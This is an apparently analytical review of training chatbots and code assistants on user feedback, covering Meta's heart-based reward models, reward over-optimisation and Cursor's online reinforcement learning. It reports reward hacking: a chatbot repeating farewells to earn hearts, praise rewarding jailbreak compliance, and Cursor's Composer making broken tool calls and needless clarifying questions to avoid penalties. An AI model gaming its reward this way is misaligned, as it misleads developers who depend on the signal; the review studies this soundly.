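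| Training data, from WildChat | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered afresh | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

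Using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but did worse than random requests on WildBench, where Vicuna ended below its starting score. Training on LMSYS conversations produced the same pattern on WildBench. On MT-Bench, the complaints from those conversations helped only Vicuna. Liu and colleagues also tried encouraging answers that drew praise and discouraging those that drew complaints. This barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score.

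They suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives an example of how this could happen. A user asks for a pasta recipe, then says it should be vegan. If a developer trains the model to answer the original request with a vegan recipe, other people who ask for pasta may get one too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash check feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question.

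The value of a reaction also depends on the quality of the user's request. Liu and colleagues scored requests for quality and found that those followed by praise scored lowest in LMSYS but highest in WildChat. In LMSYS, many of these requests were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users praised it for complying. In WildChat, people may have been thanking the model for good answers to demanding questions. A system that rewards all praise would therefore learn partly different behaviors from the two datasets. Refusals explain few of the complaints, because they made up less than 3% of answers in every group examined.

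In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that automated judges undervalue feedback. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve the answers, with or without feedback describing the fix. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two versions in the cases that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only with feedback. It preferred the corrected version just 54.6% of the time, and the figure on real conversations was 34%.

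The result for planted errors is convincing, but the result for real conversations is less so. In real conversations, an answer counted as fixed if it did what the complaint asked, which favours revisions written by a model that could see the complaint. The automatic check also agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for planted errors). Biased judging may explain some of the losses that Liu and colleagues saw on WildBench, but GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench, where complaints mostly helped. The 2026 experiments tested revisions of single answers and involved no training.

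A written correction helps a model more than a bare thumbs-down. In a smaller test, Qwen3-8B fixed about 32 percentage points more errors when the feedback explained the solution, 17 more when it only named the problem, and 10 more when it said only that something was wrong.

### Random noise and systematic bias

Users often give no sign that an answer was bad. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 review 100,000 English WildChat conversations, and it found some kind of failure in 63% of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those failures and a clear sign in only 12%, with the rest mixed. This is partly because many of the conversations end after one answer, but users also gave no overt sign in half the failures in longer conversations. When newer models answered 2,000 of the requests from the one-answer conversations, they failed much less often. Most of their remaining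 failures also drew no overt sign, which was almost guaranteed because no user was there to respond.

Among those who do react, dissatisfied users may be far more likely to leave a rating. Suppose that 90% of answers satisfy, that satisfied users rate 1 answer in 1,000, and that angry users rate 1 in 50. Then 100,000 answers produce these ratings:

| | Answers | Chance of a rating | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
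| Satisfied users | 90,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 90 positive |
| Angry users | 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 200 negative |

Negative ratings make up 200 of the 290, or 69%, although only 10% of answers were bad. Changes over time can also mislead. If the developer halves the number of bad answers, the negative share falls to 51%. If the answers stay the same but a more prominent thumbs-up button doubles the rate at which satisfied users respond, it falls to 53%. From the ratings alone, the developer could hardly tell whether the model had become much better or only the button had changed.

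Collecting more ratings doesn't correct this error, because it is a systematic bias, which pushes the estimate in the same direction every time. With 290 ratings, the standard error on the 69% figure is about 2.7 percentage points. With 29,000 it falls to about 0.27, but the estimate is still far from 10%.

Random noise in ratings can narrow the gap between two answers without changing which one ranks higher. Suppose users like one answer 80% of the time and another 60% of the time, but a fifth of all ratings are accidental clicks on the wrong button. The measured rates become 68% and 56%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, so the developer needs more ratings to detect it.

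Feedback from conversations contains both random and systematic errors. One student in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* told ChatGPT, "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong". If such mistakes are as likely to count against good answers as bad ones, they mostly cancel out over many users. Praise for breaking safety rules does not cancel out, because it consistently favours compliance. The clustering of hearts in emotional conversations that Han and colleagues observed at Meta does not cancel out either.

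A developer can reduce selection bias by asking a random sample of users for ratings, although some will decline. Random sampling doesn't help with what Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, in which a model confidently gives a wrong answer and the user believes it. These users would rate the answer as good, so developers need a check that doesn't depend on users' opinions to find such errors.

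## Training a reward model on emoji reactions and other user signals

Users leave a heart on only about one in a thousand chatbot replies, too few for a chatbot to learn from directly. Meta instead trained reward models to predict how users would react, as two of its reports describe. Han and colleagues used predicted hearts to train Meta AI, the company's general assistant. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) built similar reward models for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They decided not to use the reward models in reinforcement learning.

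### From a heart to a score

Han and colleagues also considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but chose hearts partly because they best predicted whether new users stayed. A rate of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but people who already like a product may both leave more hearts and come back more often.

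The reward model started as Llama 3 8B, a small Meta language model, with a new output layer that gives one probability. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 if the user left a heart or 0 if not. Users react to single replies, so there were no pairs to compare. To see whether this mattered, the team took a public dataset of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on those single answers. This model was only 3% less accurate at picking the better answer than one trained on full pairs. However, that test was easier than the real task because annotators had judged every answer, while a missing heart often means only that the user didn't bother to react.

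Among a million ordinary messages, about 1,000 would have a heart, and a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting none. The team therefore raised the share of hearts in its million examples to 10%. This also inflates the scores. The odds of a heart in the training data were 1 to 9, and in use they are about 1 to 999, which is 111 times lower. If the reward model is well calibrated on its training data, a score s corresponds to a real probability of

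$$p=\frac{s}{s+111(1-s)}$$

| Score in training | Chance of a heart in use |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

A score of 0.5 therefore means a chance of about 0.9%, which is nine times the average. The inflation never changes how replies rank against each other, but it matters when someone reads the score as a probability or adds it to another reward.

Han and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted live reactions. They had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each version's average score with the change in its rate of heart reactions in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong. Because none of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, the result supports using the score to check a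 new model before release, but is weaker evidence that the score stays accurate once a model is trained to raise it. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so the team expected it to improve only tone and style.

### What training on hearts changed

The chatbot was a Llama 3 70B model. During training it wrote four answers to each prompt, and the team used the best-scoring answer to update the chatbot, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, were trained on annotators' comparisons. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in every run, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

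Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the weights determined the balance between three tasks. A reply to a prompt from the heart set apparently received no helpfulness score.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
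| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. Its 95% interval runs from 19% to 37%. The interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1% to 19% and is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person may send many.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers, and only differences between such scores are meaningful, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Adding 10 to every score would leave the model's predictions unchanged but shrink the 16% loss to about 2%. The score difference behind that loss, 0.25, is more informative. If it were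 the same on every prompt, the helpfulness model would predict that annotators prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time. For the smaller weight, it would predict about 52%.

The safety violation rate rose by a little over one percentage point at both weights. Han and colleagues give no margin of error for the increase, but it doesn't fit well with their statement that training maintained safety.

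### Why farewells scored well and refusals badly

Users often leave a heart on the chatbot's goodbye at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The user's satisfaction explains both the farewell and the heart, but the reward model learned to predict a heart from the farewell itself. A policy trained on this reward model can say goodbye whether or not the user is satisfied.

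At a weight of 0.3, the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at 0.1 and reported no visible reward hacking in that version. Compared with the original chatbot, though, the 0.1 version said "bye" nearly three times as often, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one of the team's sample conversations, the 0.1 version replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice to chat.

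Farewells probably explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. If a message with "bye" receives twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total, although other closing phrases may have added more. The replies also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length barely changed. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Filtering out the word "bye" would therefore remove the most obvious fault but leave most of the change in behaviour.

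Valid refusals had the opposite problem, because they seldom earn hearts and so most get the label 0, just like bad answers. Meanwhile, a user may well leave a heart when the chatbot complies with a dangerous request. Han and colleagues tried using a small safety classifier to filter out examples that rewarded unsafe replies, but this barely reduced the bias, likely in part because good refusals still lacked hearts.

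### Why a higher score eventually stops helping

Farewells are an example of reward-model over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps raising the predicted reward after the real benefit has stopped growing. Choosing the answer with the highest score favours both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. The overrating matters more as the developer optimises harder.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed how overoptimization usually develops. Its experiments used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences. The policy's gold score first rose roughly with the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, then levelled off or fell.

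Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Moving further than about log M brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data helps slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 99% of the variation in peak reward for the smallest proxy, although plain log M did almost as well.

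Those experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new policy. More importantly, the proxy's training labels came from the same gold model that measured success. The pattern still held in runs where random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Hearts are biased as well as noisy, so more of them would only make Meta's reward model better at predicting hearts, including the ones that users leave on farewells.

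Whether Meta's version with the 0.3 weight was over-optimised also depends on the measure. It did best of the three versions on heart reactions from live users, with no sign that the gains had peaked, but the helpfulness score had already started to fall at the lower weight.

### Why annotators' preferences remained the main reward

Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of their character model between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from Llama 3.1 70B. They tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight afterwards. A cycle went roughly as follows:

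1. The team collected conversations with the current version, filtered them for privacy and safety, and took a balanced sample. No character could supply more than 3% of it.
2. Annotators compared pairs of replies for how engaging they were, rewrote poor ones, and marked false refusals and stock phrases.
3. The team trained reward models on these comparisons, then used them to pick the best of several new replies to recent prompts, a step called rejection sampling.
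4. It fine-tuned the language model on the selected replies and other data, made small corrections with DPO, and finished with reinforcement learning.
5. If the new version passed offline checks, the team ran a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on each version.

The A/B tests mainly measured engagement breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test, such as days, in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all, though Nie and colleagues don't specify what activity they counted. Depth alone can mislead. If half the users send 2 messages each and the other half send 10, depth is 6, and it rises to 10 if all the light users leave. Breadth would fall in that case, so a developer needs both measures.

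Engagement and heart reactions don't measure whether a chatbot is good for its users. A person may talk to a character for longer because the conversations are worthwhile, or because they are lonely and find it hard to stop. Both cases would count as success in the two Meta reports, which include no measure of whether users were better off.

Seven of the eight deployed versions increased both breadth, by up to 8.8%, and depth, by up to 19.4%. Some of this growth came from new features, such as letting characters generate images on request, which added 1.7% to breadth. The rate at which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. However, math and coding performance declined. Version 7 scored 50.5% on the MATH benchmark and 66.6% on MBPP, a coding test, while the Llama model it was based on scored 68.0% and 86.0%.

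Nie and colleagues kept annotators' preferences as the main reward because they could control the quality and mix of annotated data, whereas user signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Annotators' labels were also noisy. Training appeared to barely improve the reward models when the team tested them against single annotators' labels, but accuracy rose from about 67% to 71% on pairs where three annotators agreed.

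Annotated data also became outdated within weeks. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 57.2% of October's comparisons from logged chats, but in only 50.3% of those from live chats with annotators, about the same as guessing. Adding October's data raised these figures to 72.1% and 64.4%, and accuracy on the September data stayed about as high. This is direct evidence for retraining reward models regularly, which the laboratory comparisons of online and offline training did not provide.

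### Four biases in models of user behaviour

The same team trained classifiers to predict several user signals, including a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. Predictions of a thumbs-up and of another message mostly agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better. The team used both predictions as extra scores in rejection sampling, but four biases made them unsuitable as a reward for reinforcement learning.

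| Bias | What users do | What the classifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer | Long answers score higher than questions |
| Ending bias | Give a thumbs-up as the conversation closes, amid thanks and good wishes | Flattery and farewells score higher |
| Uneven reaction rates | React much more in some uses than others, for example romantic role-play compared with image requests | The type of conversation predicts the score |
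| Confounding context | React because earlier replies pleased them | The user's existing mood predicts the score |

Nie and colleagues link the ending bias to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. They describe all four biases as observations and don't measure how much each one contributed.

The first two are the most dangerous in reinforcement learning because the policy controls whether it asks a question or says goodbye. The other two depend largely on the conversation so far, which is the same for every candidate reply to a prompt, so they should partly cancel out when a developer compares those replies. They can still do harm, because a classifier that relies on context may learn less about what distinguishes a good reply from a bad one. A policy might also learn to steer conversations towards the types that get more reactions.

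Rejection sampling limits the damage from flaws in the classifier because it only chooses among a few replies that existing models have written. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy toward whatever scores well, so it has many more chances to exploit those flaws.

By contrast, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that training a video recommender on direct user feedback increased watch time more than training it with a reward model (0.610% versus 0.537% in live tests). Using real reactions avoids the errors of a model that predicts them, and a video service gets feedback each time it shows a video. A chatbot that receives one heart per thousand messages has far less direct feedback. As with other measures of engagement, watch time may rise without benefiting users.

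### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

Version 12 of the character model failed even though annotators' preferences were the main reward. Before each release, the team measured the new version's win rate, which is how often a reward model scored its reply above the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from user traffic but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed.

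Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into areas where the reward model was unreliable. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team later changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it.

The team then set a ceiling of 65% on the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within it and engagement grew again, though the changes to data and guidelines may have contributed. The rule is based on one failure and three successes, and a large real improvement could also exceed 65%. The gap between the two win rates was probably the better warning, because a real improvement should not make a model much worse on internal prompts.

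Capping each release's win rate doesn't limit the total change. If a single reward model scored eight successive steps, each with a 60% win rate, the odds of 1.5 to 1 would multiply at each step, and the model would score the last version above the first about 96% of the time. Small steps are safer only if the developer gathers new judgements between them and retrains the reward model.

### Recent prompts and inherited habits

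The character team also ran a live test of whether training on newer prompts increases engagement. It trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth.

Each prompt includes the conversation so far, so recent prompts contain replies close to the model's own. Recent prompts also reflect what users currently want to talk about, and the test can't separate the two effects. Nie and colleagues report no margin of error for the result.

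Training on recent conversations can also pass on bad habits. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could no longer increase the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model imitating the style of earlier turns. If one version overuses emojis, the next can learn to do the same from the logged conversations, even with an unbiased reward model. The team now cleans prompts as well as checking rewards.

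Selecting difficult prompts by lowest average reward caused another problem. Long conversations scored lower regardless of quality, so role-play and romantic chats appeared four times too often. The team switched to prompts on which the model's replies varied most in score. This method relies only on differences between replies to the same prompt, which a preference-based reward model can meaningfully measure.

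### Combining rewards so that one cannot replace another

At Meta AI, Han and colleagues controlled reward hacking mainly by trying several weights and preferring a lower one. This reduced the farewells but did not remove their cause. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, points out that each part of a weighted sum adds to the reward independently, so a model can earn points for good habits even when its answer is wrong.

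Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that changing the weights may not help if one goal is much easier than another, because the model tends to pursue the easy one anyway. Adding a farewell is certainly easier than giving better help. One remedy is to make the easier reward conditional on the harder one:

$$r_{\text{easy}}'=\begin{cases}r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}}\ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

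where t is a threshold. In their maths experiments, the hard goal was a correct answer and the easy one was staying within a length limit. Conditioning improved performance on the more important goal more than a larger weight did.

Han and colleagues propose the same idea for hearts, counting the heart reward only if the helpfulness model also scores the reply highly, but leave it to future work. A goodbye would remain acceptable at the end of a conversation but should earn no heart reward in reply to a greeting. This looks more promising than adjusting weights because it addresses why farewells earned high rewards. The helpfulness model would have to score replies to the heart prompts, and because its scores have no fixed zero, a single threshold would be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others. The threshold should instead depend on how other answers to the same prompt score.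 Even then, a flattering reply that passed the threshold would still earn extra reward, and valid refusals would need separate protection.

Wang and colleagues offer a smoother version. For each property, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, they subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and add up the results as

$$u=\sum_i \log\sigma\left(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Each term is the log of the probability that the answer beats the reference on that property. If those judgements are independent, the sum is the log of the probability that the answer beats the references on all of them. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has 45% on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total. With the transformed scores, training favours the first answer, because its joint probability is 81%, against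 about 45% for the second. The transformation also adds little reward for improving a score that is already high, which reduces the incentive to exploit the reward model. In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, it produced better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than a plain sum, as judged by another model.

The training algorithm can also lose information when it combines rewards. GRPO normally adds the rewards for each answer, then rescales the totals within each group of answers to a prompt. If a group has two answers and one earns nothing, the other gets the same credit whether it earned one reward or two. Liu and colleagues rescale each reward separately before adding them, so earning both counts for more. This improved results in tool use, maths and coding. It might backfire for heart predictions, because rescaling would make tiny differences in a noisy score count as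 much as large differences in helpfulness.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) trains a separate policy for each reward instead of adding the rewards together. It trains another policy to represent failures, then merges them all with weights that developers can adjust without retraining. The paper reports better results on scientific reasoning, tool use, and helpfulness with safety than methods that combine rewards. The method would not necessarily solve Meta's problem, because a policy trained only on heart reactions would presumably say goodbye even more often, and the merged model could do the same.

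## Frequent updates from accepted and rejected suggestions

A code editor collects far more reactions than Meta's chatbot, and they arrive within seconds. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. With this much feedback, Cursor can use acceptances and rejections directly as the reward, without a reward model to predict them.

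### A reward that teaches the model when to show nothing

The editor calls Tab whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, often when their next action is impossible to predict. A wrong suggestion then distracts them. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used to handle this with a separate filter. According to a 2022 analysis that Jain cites, the filter used 11 features to score each suggestion, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions.

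Jain explains the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Showing a suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. To use a different threshold t, a developer can set the reward to 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one.

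Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more edits there. Jain doesn't give the full formula or say exactly what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Under that rule, a long suggestion that a programmer accepts after reading it for twelve seconds counts as rejected.

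### The policy gradient and the need for new releases

To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy-gradient method. It relies on the formula

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,R(s,a)\big]$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, J for the average reward, s for the state of the programmer's code, a for what the model does (make a particular suggestion or show nothing), and R for the reward. The term ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of a. Multiplying it by the reward makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely, with a third as much force for a rejection. Training averages these changes over many suggestions and takes a small step in the resulting direction.

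Suppose that in one situation Tab makes a certain suggestion with probability q and otherwise shows nothing. If a single number, the log-odds of q, controls this choice, the expected update to that number is

$$q(1-q)(p-0.25)$$

At q = 0.5, the update is +0.0375 for a suggestion that programmers accept 40% of the time and −0.0375 for one they accept 10% of the time. The update shrinks towards zero as q does. Once Tab has almost stopped making a suggestion, it gets almost no evidence about whether programmers would now want it.

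JetBrains, another maker of code editors, had a similar problem with filters. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* that they must switch off existing filters to collect unbiased training data for new ones, because they can't observe how users respond to suggestions that a filter hides. Switching filters off makes the product worse, so they had much less of this data.

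The policy-gradient formula averages over what the current model would do, but after an update, the existing logs contain reactions to the previous version's suggestions. If that version made a suggestion in 60% of similar situations and the new one makes it in 20%, the old logs contain three times as many reactions to it as the new version would receive. A developer can reweight the old data by the ratio of the two probabilities, but this becomes unreliable as the versions differ more, and it can't supply reactions to suggestions that the old version never made.

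In most reinforcement learning for language models, developers can collect fresh data without releasing the model, because a program or another model scores its outputs. Cursor, however, needs programmers to accept or reject suggestions, so it has to release each new version to collect data on it. Jain says releasing a version and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor receives about 33 million requests in two hours, although Tab shows a suggestion for only some of them. The data may still be unrepresentative, because they come only from people working at that time of day.

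### A higher accept rate with about as many acceptances

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. Jain doesn't give the earlier rate, but if it was 30%, close to the 31% at JetBrains, the figures work out as follows for the same amount of coding:

| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accept rate | 30% | 38.4% |
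| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

Programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, whatever the earlier acceptance rate was, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. But unwanted suggestions fell by about 30% in this example. The reward was designed to achieve this, but the drop doesn't show that Tab had become better at predicting code.

In JetBrains' live tests, with 157 to 278 users per programming language, adding a filter raised the accept rate by 33% to 48% without any change to the model that writes the code. The share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, but with so few users this drop was not statistically significant.

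Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, about a competing editor, objects to accept rate as a goal for the same reason. A developer can raise the rate by showing only the safest suggestions. Cognition instead held the frequency of suggestions constant and aimed for more accepted code. It reports 54% more characters per prediction at an unchanged accept rate. In interviews, some users called a model too aggressive and others called the same model too timid, so no single threshold in Cursor's simplified reward would suit everyone. Cognition responded by adding a setting for how bold the suggestions should be.

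### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. Users usually respond to an edit within an hour, well within Composer's five-hour release cycle. Jackson and colleagues say the reward is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch. They expect older data to make over-optimisation more likely.

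In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size, duration or margin of error. Composer's overall progress is weak evidence for learning from live users, because other training may have contributed much more to later versions than the gains in this test. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes that model's performance to further pretraining and reinforcement learning closely matched to real coding work. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes similar training for Composer 2.5, with reinforcement learning in a simulated version of Cursor's agent software.

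Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking. In one, Composer, which uses tools to read files and run commands, learned to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken call, so those attempts could never receive a negative reward. Cursor didn't reward them either, but when training lowers the probability of ordinary failures and ignores broken calls, some of that probability can move to the broken calls. Cursor fixed this by including them as negative examples.

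In the other case, Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question, because part of the reward depended on its edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged excessive ones, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, though it hasn't published the change. Meta's classifiers, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions.

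Both hacks let Composer avoid being judged. Tab can do this by design, because showing no suggestion earns zero reward and is often the right choice. An agent that has accepted a task should rarely have that option.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely with live users than in simulation but also more likely to be caught, because people who need working code will object. This is plausible for faults users can see, such as broken tool calls and needless questions, but less reassuring for faults they don't notice.

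### What other developers report

Alibaba Cloud's *The Next Evolution Toward Intelligent Editing* describes a 24-hour cycle for Qoder NEXT, which suggests sequences of edits. The team found that penalising a whole rejected sequence made the model too cautious. Suppose the model suggests updating a user's name, deleting the user and printing "Done", but the programmer wanted to save the user. Only the deletion is wrong, but penalising the whole sequence also discourages the correct update before it. The team's method, ActionRL, finds the first action where the accepted and rejected sequences differ and trains only on that choice. Alibaba Cloud claims a 65% higher acceptance rate but doesn't describe the test behind it.

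Microsoft gives much more detail in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). The model writes eight answers to each stored task, and another language model passes or fails them with the help of some fixed rules. User reactions affect training indirectly, because the team revised the grader's instructions over 24 rounds so that its verdicts better matched recorded acceptances and rejections. Training is still on-policy, but the grader is available at any time, so the method doesn't need the frequent releases that are necessary when live users provide the reward.

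Using a grader also allows a fairer comparison. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Two of the best predictors of acceptance were the editor version and the developer's recent accept rate, so acceptance partly reflects who is using the tool. When a grader compares eight answers to the same task, these differences between users cancel out. Cursor can't make that comparison directly because a programmer normally sees one suggestion at a time. It could subtract each user's usual accept rate from the reward, but Jain doesn't say whether it does.

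A grader may not predict what users will do. Microsoft ran complete live tests on 20 versions of its model and compared the results with scores on its offline benchmarks. No benchmark had a statistically reliable relationship with live outcomes after correction for the number of comparisons, although each phase of development included only about ten tests. Most tests lasted at least a week, partly to even out differences between days.

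Microsoft tested the model it finally released both alone and with changes to how the editor displays suggestions. The table compares each setup with the previous system and gives 95% margins of error.

| | New model alone | New model and editor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | +2.9% ± 7.5 | +4.4% ± 7.4 |
| Suggestions dismissed | +12.2% ± 12.2 | −10.1% ± 9.9 |
| Accepted characters still present after 30 seconds | −13.3% ± 7.5 | −3.3% ± 5.7 |
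| Accepted characters still present after 5 minutes | −11.6% ± 7.8 | −2.4% ± 6.0 |

With the new model alone, accepted suggestions rose slightly, if at all, while the amount of accepted code that remained clearly fell. Counting only acceptances would not have revealed this drop. It may come from shorter suggestions as well as deleted code, because the measure counts the characters kept rather than the proportion kept.

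Users also reacted very differently to the same model depending on how the editor displayed its suggestions. Dismissals fell by 22.4% when the editor stopped showing ignored suggestions again in another form. A developer who trains on live reactions could easily mistake the effect of such a change for an improvement in the model.

### What acceptance misses

Accepting code takes one keystroke, and programmers often postpone checking it, as de Moor and colleagues note. Checking later whether accepted code is still there catches some reversals, but waiting longer delays the update. A bug found the next day comes too late for a two-hour update cycle, and by then the suggestion is from an old version of the model.

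Programmers may also misjudge how much a tool helps them. De Moor and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the accept rate correlates strongly with perceived productivity. They also cite an experiment in which experienced developers felt about 20% more productive with AI, although their measured productivity was about 20% lower. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so the size of the effect may have changed.

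*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) provides the best independent evidence on Cursor's effects over time. It compares 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the increase disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The researchers found that these problems slowed later development.

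The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, before the company announced its live training, and their developers could choose models from several companies. The study therefore doesn't test whether training on acceptance makes code worse. It does show that developers can keep code that makes their projects harder to maintain, so even a reward for code that survives wouldn't account for this harm.

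Security is even harder to judge from users' behaviour, because a suggestion with a hidden vulnerability gets the same reward as a safe one if the programmer accepts both. Training then makes similar suggestions more likely. Controlled experiments have had conflicting results on whether programmers write less secure code with AI, according to He and colleagues.

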